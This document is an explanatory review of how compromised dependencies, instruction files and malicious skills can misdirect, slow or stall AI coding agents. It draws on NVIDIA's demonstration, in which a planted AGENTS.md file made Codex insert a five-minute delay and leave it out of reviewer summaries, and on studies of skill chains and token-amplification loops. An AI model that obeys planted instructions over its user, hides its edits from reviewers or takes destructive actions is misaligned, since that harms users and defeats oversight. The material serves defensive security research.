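# How a compromised software dependency can misdirect, slow or stall an AI agent

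## What an agent depends on, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by an ordinary program called the host. The host sends the model some text, carries out the action specified in the model's reply, and returns the result, repeating these steps until the task is complete. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code use this loop to read, write and run software. They usually also depend on packages, tool servers, add-ons and instruction files written by third parties.

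A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victim through a component the victim trusts. Long before agents existed, attackers were taking over popular software packages so that everyone who updated them installed the attackers' code. With an agent, content from the compromised component may also reach the model's input, where it can change what the agent does next. The agent may wait for no reason, do needless work, run up a bill or never finish.

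### One pass through the loop

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agent hosts, which they call harnesses, and found variations on a single cycle in all of them. The simplest fits its loop into about 100 lines of Python, while Codex as a whole runs to some 1.1 million lines of Rust. An OpenAI engineer, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex. Suppose a developer asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file:

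1. The host assembles the model's input. For Codex this includes general instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, a note on what the agent may write to, standing instructions from several sources, and a description of the working directory. The developer's request comes last.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action. Here it asks for a shell command that prints the README.
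3. The host runs the command.
4. The host appends the tool call and its output to the input, and sends the whole text to the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. According to Bolin, a developer's request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before that message. Codex treats every request to the model as a new one, so each must include the earlier messages and tool results, which make up the retained history. The model's context window, the maximum amount of text for one call, limits how long this history can get. When the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

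Models process text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Providers commonly bill by the token, with one rate for input and another for output. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, write the list price of a session after *t* model calls as

$$\text{cost}(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{t} (a_k x_k + b_k y_k)$$

where *x* and *y* are the numbers of input and output tokens in call *k*, and *a* and *b* are the prices of one input token and one output token. Anything that lengthens the input, lengthens the output or adds calls therefore adds to the bill. Retained history counts as input again on each call, which is why costs can grow faster than the number of calls.

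### The kinds of dependency

A dependency is any outside component the agent or its project relies on. Some run code, some supply text that ends up in the model's input, and some do both.

| Dependency | Does it run code? | Does it supply text to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Package: a library that the project imports | Yes, during installation, the build or normal use | Indirectly, through its output, its error messages and any files it writes |
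| Skill: an installable bundle of instructions for one kind of task | Often, through scripts in the bundle | Yes |
| Tool server: a program that offers tools to the agent | Yes, on the user's machine or a remote one | Yes, in the tool descriptions and in the results |
| Editor extension: an add-on to the programmer's editor | Yes, inside the editor | Indirectly, through files it writes or tools it adds |
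| Instruction file: a project's standing orders, such as AGENTS.md | No | Yes |

Products also bundle these parts. *@skills* (2026) describes a Claude Code plugin as a directory that can hold skills, tool servers, definitions of further agents, and hooks, which are commands that the host runs at set moments. A developer who installs one plugin may therefore add several kinds of dependency from the table at once.

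An agent also depends on a model file, which holds the numerical weights that turn input into output. Changing those weights can alter the agent's decisions even when the input contains no hostile text. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) cites earlier work that lists model artifacts among the routes for supply chain attacks. Developers who use a model through a provider's service never handle the file, but they still rely on the provider to protect it.

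Skills and tool servers are newer than packages, and both have spread quickly. A skill is usually built around one text file containing a name, a description and plain-language instructions, and sometimes includes scripts. Of the eleven hosts that Barbaste and colleagues examined, nine support skills in a common format and eight support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a host discover and call a server's tools. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, collected 1.43 million public skills, a ninefold increase in three months.

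Those skills have dependencies of their own. Jia and colleagues found that about 9% relied on other skills, 15% on software packages and 22% on outside services. Skills have no standard way to declare these dependencies, so the information is scattered across their metadata, prose and scripts. More than 70% of the packages that the researchers traced in npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python, came in through a reused skill. A developer who reads only the top-level skill will miss them. A skill's name is often not enough to identify it, since nearly 59% of the skills share a name with at least one other.

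According to *SkillGate* (2026), a skill file can shape an agent's behaviour as soon as it enters the model's input, whereas code in a dependency has to be called first. The difference is not quite that sharp, because many packages run scripts during installation. The paper argues more convincingly that security scanners looking for hostile code have little to find in a page of ordinary prose.

*Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) describes a shift from parts that a developer chooses when building the software to parts that the agent draws on while it runs. Tool servers are among the latter, and Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. A check at installation therefore covers only what the server offered at that time. The host may not confine the server either. Codex's sandbox, which limits access to files and the network,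 applies only to Codex's own shell tool, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

### Bad code and bad decisions

A model may follow an instruction that came from a package or a tool server. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces this problem to the way language models work. A database can keep commands and data apart, so that a customer's name is never run as a command to delete a table. A language model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Hosts label the parts of the input, and developers train models to give some labels more weight, but nothing inside the model enforces the boundary between instructions and data. Prompt injection attacks exploit this weakness, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix it.

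Some of the text an agent reads is meant to be followed as instructions. Codex labels the project's standing instructions "user", the same label it gives the developer's request. An attacker who can alter such instructions doesn't need to disguise an order as data.

A compromised package can put bad code into a product, which is the older danger, but it can also misdirect the agent that maintains the product. Suppose an agent maintains the code of an online shop, and an attacker takes over a package the shop uses for handling dates. If the new release contains a slow routine, the shop's pages take longer to load, but the agent behaves normally. The attacker could instead leave the date routines alone and have the package add an instruction to the project's instruction file that makes the agent repeat a long series of tests after every trivial edit. The shop's customers would notice nothing,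 but its owner would pay for the extra work and wait longer for each change.

The two can also combine, when a misdirected agent writes the bad code itself. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a laboratory demonstration in which a malicious library overwrote a project's instruction file, and Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program it was editing. This is harder to clean up than a fault in the package itself, which the developer can fix by going back to an earlier release. The agent's edits stay in the project after the package is removed, and so does the altered instruction file until somebody notices it.

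*The LiteLLM attack was a warning shot for Agentic AI supply chains*, an SC Media column by a security vendor's product chief, argues that a compromised dependency can influence which actions an agentic system selects. This is technically sound, because LiteLLM passes requests from an application to many different models and so handles their input and output. Three of the eleven hosts in Barbaste and colleagues' study use it for that purpose. However, the malicious release that prompted the column stole credentials and configuration data. It is evidence that attackers can compromise a package in that position, but the column reports no case in which they used one to steer an agent.

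### Delay, slowdown, stall and exhaustion

An inserted delay is a wait that serves no purpose. It can slow the software the agent writes, which affects that software's users, or the agent's own work, which affects its operator. Degraded performance is broader. The program or agent still finishes, but it takes more time or steps than the job requires, or does the job worse. A stalled workflow has stopped making progress. The agent may be waiting for a reply that never comes, or repeating steps that don't advance the task. The fourth effect is resource exhaustion, in which the machine runs out of memory or reaches its process limit, or the account runs out of tokens, quota or money.

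One effect often leads to another. A tool that returns far too much text first slows the agent and increases its cost, then stalls the workflow by filling the context window or using up the quota. The visible symptom may therefore be an indirect result of the original problem.

Denial of service is the older of two security terms for attacks of this kind. *Denial of service (DoS)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as preventing authorized access to resources or delaying time-critical operations. Time-critical may mean milliseconds or hours, depending on the service. By that definition, a five-minute delay is a denial of service in a payment system but may be only a nuisance in an overnight report.

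Denial of wallet is an attack on the victim's funds. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined it for serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a customer's functions on demand and charges for their running time. A flood of requests that would once have crashed a server now makes the cloud company supply more machines, so the service stays up and the customer gets a larger bill. Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack when they wrote, and worked out the likely forms from denial-of-service methods. One was a slow "leech" that triggers functions indefinitely at a rate low enough to pass for real traffic. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025), conventional monitoring can be expected to miss such attacks because the service often keeps working normally.

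Kelly and colleagues considered denial of wallet unique to serverless computing. Zhang and colleagues use the term for any attack in which an adversary cheaply triggers work that someone else pays for. They apply it to agents that call tools. The victim's agent calls a compromised tool during an ordinary task, and the provider charges the victim for processing whatever the tool returns. The attacker doesn't need the victim's password or access to the victim's machine.

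A spending limit changes the effect of the attack but doesn't prevent it. Kelly and colleagues observed that timeouts and caps on requests turn a denial of wallet into a denial of service, because the attacker can use up the allowance and leave none for real users. Zhang and colleagues point out that a budget likewise keeps an agent's costs from continuing to grow, but may stop the task before it is complete.

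OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, part of a widely used list of security risks for applications built on language models, covers both service disruption and financial loss. It describes an application that lets its users make too many requests, but a poisoned dependency can cause the same consumption even when every user behaves properly. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition of the list keeps supply-chain risks and unbounded consumption as separate entries. The attacks described here fall under both.

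### When nobody is watching

A developer watching the agent is a crude but useful safeguard. Someone who asks for a one-line change and sees the agent still working ten minutes later will probably interrupt it, but few people would notice a task using a third more tokens than it should. The safeguard disappears when the agent runs overnight or starts automatically each time a colleague submits code, yet the agent remains just as powerful. *Securing Agentic Workflows*, Dartmouth's guidance for developer teams, warns that coding agents work with minimal input and hold the same system permissions as the user.

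The remaining protection is the host's own checks, which vary widely. Agents get stuck even without an attacker, so some hosts check for repetition. Google's Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls and by default allows 100 turns in a session. Barbaste and colleagues found no such detector in Codex or in the March 2026 source of Claude Code, which left the user to step in. Pi, an open-source host designed to have a small core, deliberately omits a repetition detector, a turn limit and an automatic cost cut-off. OpenCode, another open-source host, sets no limit on steps by default. After three identical tool calls in a row, it asks the user whether to continue, but nobody is there to answer during an overnight run.

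Operators can add their own limits around any of these hosts. Without such limits, a run in most of the eleven systems ends when the model responds without calling a tool, so a dependency can prolong the run with text that keeps the model calling tools.

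## A demonstrated case: a library that made a coding agent insert a delay

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, ran the experiment in which Codex added a five-minute delay to a program. The team wrote a malicious library, built a small program that used it, and asked Codex for an unrelated edit to that program. Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, a guide for Codex users, dates NVIDIA's account of the attack to 20 April 2026. The team attacked its own project, and its post reports no use of the method by real attackers.

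### From the library to the pull request

The program, written in Go, passes the text "Hello, World!" through a function in the malicious library, which returns it unchanged, and then prints it. NVIDIA's listed settings include a container image, a setup script and a switch for the agent's internet access, which the team left turned off. These settings match Codex's cloud service, where the agent works in an isolated container on OpenAI's machines. The agent can submit its edits as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it into the project.

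The attack ran as follows:

1. The developer asks Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI", and Codex starts the task in a new container.
2. The library's code runs inside that container. It looks for an environment variable (a named setting that any program can read) that marks the surroundings as Codex's. On a machine without the variable, the library does nothing unusual.
3. When the library finds the variable, it writes an AGENTS.md file into the project, replacing any that is already there.
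4. Codex treats the file as the project's standing instructions. They call for a five-minute sleep at the start of the main function, where a Go program begins, and they claim priority over the developer's request.
5. Codex inserts the sleep and opens a pull request.

The agent also kept the change out of the summaries that reviewers read.

The finished program still prints "Hello, World!". The planted instructions excluded whatever the developer had asked for, so Codex did the attacker's task instead. This shouldn't happen under the AGENTS.md format's own rules. According to a copy of the format's FAQ on Ted Neward's site, a user's explicit prompts override everything in the file. But that rule is a convention that works only if the model follows it.

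It isn't clear when the library wrote the file. NVIDIA describes the write as part of the build, but in the code it published, the library writes the file only when the program calls the library's function. Downloading or compiling a Go library doesn't call its functions, so something must have run the program or a test of it. Daniel Vaughan describes the library as running during the setup command, but that command only tidies the project's list of dependencies and downloads what is missing.

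The timing matters because, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads instruction files once per run, before it does any work. Codex would miss a file that appeared mid-task unless it found the file while exploring the project. NVIDIA reports only that the agent detected the file and followed it.

The attack would be easier in some other languages. Vaughan points out that JavaScript, Python and Rust packages can all run code while a developer installs or builds them. In Codex's cloud service, setup finishes before the agent starts, so an instruction file written by an installation script would already be in place.

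### What the agent added to the attack

The library only detected Codex, wrote a text file and returned its input. It contained no delay and did not change the program's source code. Codex itself found the main function, imported Go's standard timing package, inserted the sleep and submitted the result for review.

Removing the library wouldn't remove the sleep, because the agent's code relies only on Go's built-in timing package. To clean up properly, the developer would have to check every edit the agent made while the library was present.

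A pull request also gives the attacker a way out of the container. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex's cloud service removes configured secrets once setup ends and, by default, cuts off internet access. Under those defaults, malicious code that first runs after setup has little to steal and no internet connection to send it over. The agent's edits still leave the container because the service is designed to deliver them.

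How much an attacker gains from this depends on the library. The library in NVIDIA's demonstration would have shipped with the finished program anyway, because the program imports it. A library used only for testing normally isn't included in the product, but an attacker who can steer the agent through it can still get a change into the product.

Writing an instruction file may also work better than giving the agent orders more directly. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes a test in which a project's code raised an error suggesting that the agent install a supposedly missing package. Every agent configuration refused to install it in every run. The agents noticed that the project's dependency list and README didn't mention the package, and that the project already contained the module in question. The same models were much less suspicious of install instructions in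 a project's own requirements file or README. An AGENTS.md file has even more authority, because the agent is meant to obey it. The test involved installing packages, so it is only indirect evidence about delays.

### How much the demonstration proves

NVIDIA gives no success rate, number of trials or model version. The post shows that Codex followed the planted file at least once before NVIDIA reported the attack in July 2025. The attack could have worked nearly every time or only after many attempts, and a newer model might refuse.

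The project was also very simple. Real projects often have tests that would fail if the program took five minutes to start, and reviewers who know the code. NVIDIA doesn't report that anyone merged the pull request, and it acknowledges that other security controls could and should catch such a change.

The team also did not measure the effect on a working service. The program would wait five minutes each time it started, so the harm would depend on how often it started. In a queue, the wait could delay the jobs behind it. The delay would also slow an agent that had to run the program to test its next edit.

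Later work gives a better idea of how readily Codex follows planted instruction files, although none of it involves a delay. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, describes a test by the security company Backslash in which a planted instruction made the command-line version of Codex copy a file of cloud credentials before carrying out a request to say hello. Codex was running in a mode meant for unattended work, which doesn't ask the user to approve each command. Waizman notes that any process able to write to AGENTS.md could plant such an instruction, which would include a library like NVIDIA's. Waizman gives no success rate either.

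Forever Security, another vendor, did measure a success rate after finding a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the file was written to make Codex install a malicious package, but Forever's software blocked the installation. When the company recreated the attack, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the real package. The researchers also wrote a file for Claude Code that used a quite different attack, which succeeded about half the time.

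Attackers have therefore used instruction files outside the laboratory, but this case doesn't show them using the route NVIDIA demonstrated. According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), the instructions came from neither a dependency nor a code repository. The instruction file also led to a malicious package, whereas in NVIDIA's demonstration the package came first.

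The 90% figure can't be used to estimate the one NVIDIA left out, because the two files were written differently. Forever attributes its file's success partly to its being long and dull, with 13 KB of what looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Codex refused a short request to install the package. NVIDIA's file was much blunter and openly claimed authority over the user, so current models might be more likely to treat it as suspicious.

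### The argument over added risk

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025, with a technical report and a working proof of concept. On 24 July, OpenAI asked how much risk the attack added beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether reviewers would see the change in the diff, the line-by-line record of an edit's changes. NVIDIA replied on 28 July, citing attacks that use AI to adapt to their target and the limits of checking diffs by hand. The report then went through OpenAI's internal channels until 30 July, and NVIDIA had to follow up to clarify its status.

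On 19 August OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond what attackers could already achieve with compromised dependencies and "existing inference APIs", the services through which programs send requests to a model. It planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because the attack starts with a malicious dependency that can already run code, but still argues that agents add a new dimension to the old risk.

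OpenAI has a good case, at least for a five-minute sleep. A library that can write an instruction file can usually edit the program's source code too. It could have inserted the same sleep in the same place with a few lines of ordinary code, and that edit would also have remained after the library was removed. NVIDIA didn't test this simpler attack, so it is hard to say how much the agent contributed. Codex might have included the library's edit in its pull request without comment, or noticed an edit it hadn't made and told the developer.

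The agent is more useful to the attacker when the change is harder to make. A simple script can find the main function in any runnable Go program. But slowing a database query in a way that fits the surrounding code requires some understanding of the project, and the attacker can't prepare for every project that might install the library. An agent can read the code and work out where the change should go.

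OpenAI may have been answering this point when it mentioned inference APIs, since malicious code could send the project's files to an outside model and ask for a tailored edit. That would work on a laptop with an open internet connection, but not from inside the container while the agent's internet access was off, as it was in NVIDIA's experiment. There the obvious model for the attacker to use was the victim's own agent, which the victim would be paying for.

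OpenAI's question about the diff was also reasonable. In a program this small, a reviewer could hardly miss a five-minute sleep or the unchanged greeting, but a subtler edit in a long pull request would be easier to overlook. Agents now do some of the reviewing too. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* reports that Codex reviews every pull request at OpenAI and suggests that teams can use AGENTS.md to direct Codex to their review guidelines. If a poisoned instruction file reached the reviewing agent, it could also affect the review.

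Some damage can occur before the review is over, because many teams run automatic checks on a pull request as soon as it arrives. NVIDIA suggests that attackers could use such checks to run their own code, though it didn't demonstrate this. The delay alone would make every check that starts the program sit idle for five minutes, possibly on a machine the project's owner is paying for.

OpenAI is right that the attack requires no new way in, and NVIDIA hasn't shown that the agent made this particular attack much more powerful. The comparison with an ordinary compromised dependency is less convincing for investigating the incident. If the library had edited the source code itself, a record of the files it wrote would show the damaged file. In NVIDIA's attack, that record shows only AGENTS.md. The harmful edit appears to be the agent's normal work, so investigators have to connect it to AGENTS.md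 themselves.

### Codex's handling of instruction files since the report

OpenAI's documentation still describes Codex as loading instruction files automatically. Codex collects them from the user's Codex settings directory, the top of the project and each folder down to the one where the agent is working, then joins them, up to 32 KiB by default. Files closer to the working folder override earlier ones. The documentation doesn't describe any check on who or what wrote a file.

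By default, Codex's sandbox lets commands write to the project, including AGENTS.md, but makes the .git, .codex and .agents directories read-only. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* says the read-only restrictions prevent direct changes to Codex's configuration and to scripts that Git runs automatically. Vaughan found no integrity check or default write protection for AGENTS.md in version 0.128.0 of the command-line program. Users can make the file read-only, but this doesn't help if a dependency changes it before Codex starts.

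Codex also checks whether the user trusts a project. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* states that Codex ignores a project's own configuration files and hooks unless the user has marked the project as trusted. Forever's researchers found that Codex follows AGENTS.md only in trusted folders. This check protects someone who opens a stranger's project, but NVIDIA's library would write to a project the developer already trusts.

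Waizman reports that Codex now refuses to run the planted command from the Backslash test, since the command targets a known location for credentials. This caution wouldn't necessarily stop NVIDIA's attack, because a sleep statement touches no sensitive file and programs often have legitimate reasons to wait.

Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent can still do harm inside the area where the sandbox lets it write. Its example is an agent that tampers with a project's copy of a code-formatting tool. Git often ignores the folder that holds such tools, so the change may not show up among the project's edits. If the user's editor runs the formatter whenever a file is saved, the altered code runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on the model's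 training to help prevent this, so the model still has to recognise when an instruction doesn't reflect what the user wants.

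## Other routes from a dependency to the agent's decisions, and which ones attackers have used

Instruction files are one of several ways a dependency can influence an agent. Skills and tool servers supply text that the host passes to the model in normal use, so an attacker who controls one doesn't need to overwrite any of the project's files. A service that relays requests to the model can change the model's replies before returning them. Packages and editor extensions can start an agent or alter one that is already installed.

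### Harmful examples in a skill's documentation

A skill's documentation often includes sample code and configuration files, which coding agents tend to copy into their own work and then run. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this habit by hiding harmful code among useful examples. For instance, a skill might include a working routine for reading PDF files that also sends the machine's stored settings to an outside server. Such a skill contains no instructions for the agent to do anything harmful.

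The researchers started with 81 handmade malicious skills and used Claude Opus 4.6 to expand the set to 1,070. The skills covered fifteen types of attack, including credential theft and redirected package downloads. They ran every skill in eight combinations of host and model, each time asking the agent to use the skill to process a file. A Claude model sorted the results into refusals, cases where the agent wrote the harmful code without running it, and cases where it ran the code. Two security experts reviewed a tenth of the results and largely agreed with the model's ratings.

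Agents wrote or ran the harmful code in 11.6% to 33.5% of tests, and ran it in 2.3% to 27.1%, depending on the combination of model and agent software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code ran it least often, and skills that openly ordered that combination to run something harmful never succeeded.

Some of these figures are too low because their totals include runs that failed for technical reasons. With GPT-5.4 in Codex, 61% of runs ended in an error. The agent wrote or ran the harmful code in about 30% of the runs that worked, compared with the reported 11.6% of all runs. That would move Codex from the lowest rate in the study to the third highest, although the failed runs may have differed from the rest.

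The host also affected how often models ran the harmful code. OpenHands, an open-source host, relied on the model's own caution, whereas Claude Code added permission checks. GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code in 2.4% of tests in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands. Sonnet 4.6's rate also rose, from 2.3% in Claude Code to 10.7% in OpenHands, so Qu and colleagues go too far when they argue that strong safety training makes such checks nearly redundant. They base this on Sonnet running only five skills in OpenHands that it had refused in Claude Code, but most of the increase came from skills it hadn't refused in Claude Code. The checks may have stopped it from running harmful code that it was willing to write.

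Only one of the 1,070 skills got all three models tested in Claude Code to run its harmful code. That skill contained a nine-line script that added an attacker's server to the places where pip, Python's package installer, looks for packages. The models treated this as routine setup. In a separate test, Codex created similar files without breaking any rule of its sandbox, and the files remained after the session ended. A skill can therefore lead to a second supply-chain attack through the packages the developer installs next.

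A scanner called SkillScan caught 90.7% of the malicious skills. It missed 99, and 27 of those, or 2.5% of the full set, also got past the models' safety training.

### Skills that contain no code

An attacker can also leave the code out of the skill. In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote skills whose harmful part was a set of rules presented as company policy. One rule required the agent to collect details of its environment and report them to a monitoring office. The agent wrote and ran code to do this, and the code sent the machine's passwords and keys to the attacker.

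The team wrote six skills to steal data and six to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. They paired each skill with 50 ordinary tasks, making 600 test cases, and tried these with three models in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many people run on their own computers. They counted a theft as complete only if their test server received the exact secrets. Depending on the combination, complete theft succeeded in 28.00% to 77.67% of cases, and the download attack in 2.67% to 67.33%.

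GPT-5.4 mini had the highest average rate of complete theft, at 62.11%, and Liu and colleagues conclude from this that more capable and better-trained models are more vulnerable. Their other results point to a simpler explanation, as GPT-5.4 mini seems to have been about as likely as MiniMax-M2.7 to follow the rules but better at working out what the attacker wanted. MiniMax-M2.7 made the forbidden connection slightly more often, in about 85% of cases against 82%, but frequently sent harmless details such as the computer's name. It was also more than twice as likely to download and run the attacker's program.

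Neither SkillScan nor LLM Guard, a set of classifiers that look for signs of an attack in text, detected any of the original prose skills. When Liu and colleagues ran the same scanners on skills with harmful examples of the kind Qu and colleagues used, SkillScan caught 91.61% and LLM Guard 99.81%. For skills that kept the harmful code in a separate script, the rates were 62.00% and 96.00%. The result for prose comes from only twelve skills, and both scanners rely heavily on known patterns. Liu and colleagues suggest using a second language model to compare a skill's instructions with what its author says it does, but they didn't test this.

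Neither team tried to slow an agent down. An attacker who wanted to would probably need less disguise, because an instruction to repeat the tests or wait for a service is already ordinary prose. These scanners are good at finding passwords and connections to strange servers, and such an instruction involves neither.

### Chains of skills

Agents usually refuse a skill that openly tells them to do something the user has forbidden. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, divided the attack among several skills and had the agent write the message that connects them. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some files and wants the originals kept:

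1. The first skills help the agent write the summary.
2. They also have it keep a progress record. The record correctly notes that the summary is finished, and falsely adds that one of the originals is approved for deletion.
3. A later skill tells the agent to read the record and act on it.
4. The agent deletes the original, and the user still receives a good summary.

The researchers built the chains with a program called APEX, which tried each chain on an isolated copy of the task and rewrote the step where the chain failed. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew what kind of task the user would set and that all the malicious skills were available to the agent. Each chain had one of four aims: sending files out, running a downloaded script, deleting a file, or putting false content into the finished work. Across six models, the chains succeeded in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%). The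 success rate was at least 54.8% for every combination of model and aim.

The attack succeeded far more often when it was divided among several skills. On GPT-5.4, the full chain succeeded in 84.3% of attempts, compared with 17.4% when all the instructions were merged into one skill and 3.5% when a single skill simply stated the harmful aim. The merged version also lacked the written record, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the record from the effect of using several skills. APEX had also refined the full chain through trial runs, and the paper doesn't describe similar tuning for the other two versions.

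In another test, the researchers changed the record to show that the action was unauthorized but left the later skill's instructions unchanged. GPT-5.4 still carried out the action in 27.0% of attempts. False approval helps the attack, but a skill's instruction is sometimes enough without it.

Dong and colleagues also show mathematically why an agent can't settle the matter by studying the record more carefully. Let FA be the probability that it allows an action the user has forbidden, and FD the probability that it refuses one the user has permitted. If the agent decides only from the record and whatever else it sees at that moment, then

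$$FA + FD \geq 1 - TV(P_+, P_-)$$

Here $P_+$ is the distribution of what the agent sees when the user permits the action, and $P_-$ is the distribution when the user forbids it. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. An attacker can write the same false approval in both cases, so TV can be close to 0, and the two error rates then add up to at least about 1. An agent that never deletes a protected file would also have to refuse nearly every legitimate deletion. The agent can avoid this trade-off by checking the user's original request.

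The user may have little reason to suspect an attack. On GPT-5.4, the agent's pass rate on the task's own checks changed by an average of only 2.6 percentage points under these attacks. Some other models did noticeably worse at their tasks. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate fell by 23 points when the attacker aimed to send files out.

Dong and colleagues didn't test the chains against a scanner, but they describe another 2026 project, CompoSkill, which searches for harmful combinations of skills that each pass a scanner alone. Checking skills one at a time is unlikely to reveal an attack that depends on how they work together.

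### A chain that keeps the agent working

The same study includes a fifth kind of chain, called Work Loop, which is the most relevant to slow and expensive agents. The record contains a note that the current piece of work is complete and a proposal to start another. A later skill includes an instruction to follow the proposal. Each round can look like part of the job, and the agent doesn't have to delete or leak anything.

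In the simplest version of the researchers' cost model, each round uses *b* tokens on average and the agent starts another round with probability *p*. The expected total is

$$b + pb + p^2b + \cdots = \frac{b}{1-p}$$

If *p*, the probability that the agent continues after each round, is 0.5, the agent completes two rounds on average. It completes ten if *p* is 0.9 and twenty if *p* is 0.95. When *p* is already high, a small increase can therefore double the average number of rounds. In practice, a limit on tokens or time would eventually end the run.

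The researchers ran Work Loop on fifteen tasks with each model. For each task, they calculated the amplification factor by dividing the tokens used under attack by the tokens used in a normal run, then averaged the factors.

| Model | Average amplification factor | Task checks passed normally | Task checks passed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.39 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.33 | 78.8% | 42.5% |
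| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.66 | 57.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.00 | 88.5% | 80.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14.42 | 46.0% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.20 | 69.9% | 56.6% |

Kimi passed as many checks as before but used 36 times as many tokens, so someone who looked only at the finished work would miss the attack. Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek and Grok produced much worse work. The study doesn't explain this difference or report what the agents used the extra tokens for.

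These averages are rough because, with only fifteen tasks, one runaway task can raise the figure considerably. The results also changed sharply when the researchers split the same attack across a different number of skills. On GPT-5.4, the factor was 2.69 with four skills, 15.00 with five and 4.71 with six, even though the sixth skill was only filler. The experiment shows that a chain of skills can make an agent use many times more tokens than normal, but the multiple depends heavily on the setup.

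### Malicious skills outside the laboratory

Attackers have already used skills against real users. Liu and colleagues cite ClawHavoc, a campaign that spread malicious skills through ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry. The skills secretly collected cloud credentials and took over developers' working environments. The security company Koi, which reported the campaign, counted 341 malicious skills.

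Attackers also seem to rely heavily on the written part of a skill. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of confirmed malicious skills that found 84.2% of the malicious behaviour in the main instruction file and the rest in code. This makes the laboratory work on prose more relevant, but attackers may not be using the same techniques. They can use an instruction file to tell the agent to download and run a program, which is much cruder than leading it to write one.

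### Why common flaws can be poor targets

An attacker can exploit mistakes in an honest author's skill instead of publishing a malicious one. Li and colleagues scanned all 48,682 skills listed on ClawHub in March 2026 for such mistakes and reviewed 3,428 flagged cases by hand. In the attack they studied, the user installs a legitimate skill, and the attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or email that the agent later reads.

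Outdated packages were the most common problem. Of the 3,128 skills for which the researchers could determine exact package versions, 1,555 (49.6%) relied on a version with a publicly known vulnerability. In most of these, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. Six months later, authors had removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of the cases that the researchers could recheck.

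Input from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%), so very few of these vulnerabilities could be used by an attacker. Many skills listed a package but never loaded it, or used a different part of it. Others needed the package only during development. A scanner that counts outdated packages would flag all 1,555 skills.

Mistakes in the skills' own code were rarer but much easier to exploit. Li and colleagues confirmed that 315 skills, about 0.6% of the registry, passed input from the agent to a system command or a code interpreter without an effective check. In a sandbox, they managed to exploit 21 of the 22 flaws they tried in skills' own code, but none of the 14 package vulnerabilities they tried. They chose these cases to cover different types of flaw, so the results don't give reliable rates for the whole registry.

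The team then gave 200 flagged skills to a working agent based on GPT-4o mini, along with outside content containing a harmless test command. The test command ran with 97 of the skills, or 48.5%. In 95 of those cases, however, the agent had copied the attacker's text into its own command line, and the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, ran the test command before the skill started. More than half of the 97 skills didn't have the flaw that the scanner flagged.

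To confirm the cause, the researchers replaced the shell with a tool that starts a program and passes its inputs as plain text. Only 10 of the attacks still worked, or 5.0% of the skills in the sample. The main weakness was in how the agent launched the skills, so correcting the skills would not have removed it. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. The problem remains wherever a host lets a model put outside text into a shell command without protection.

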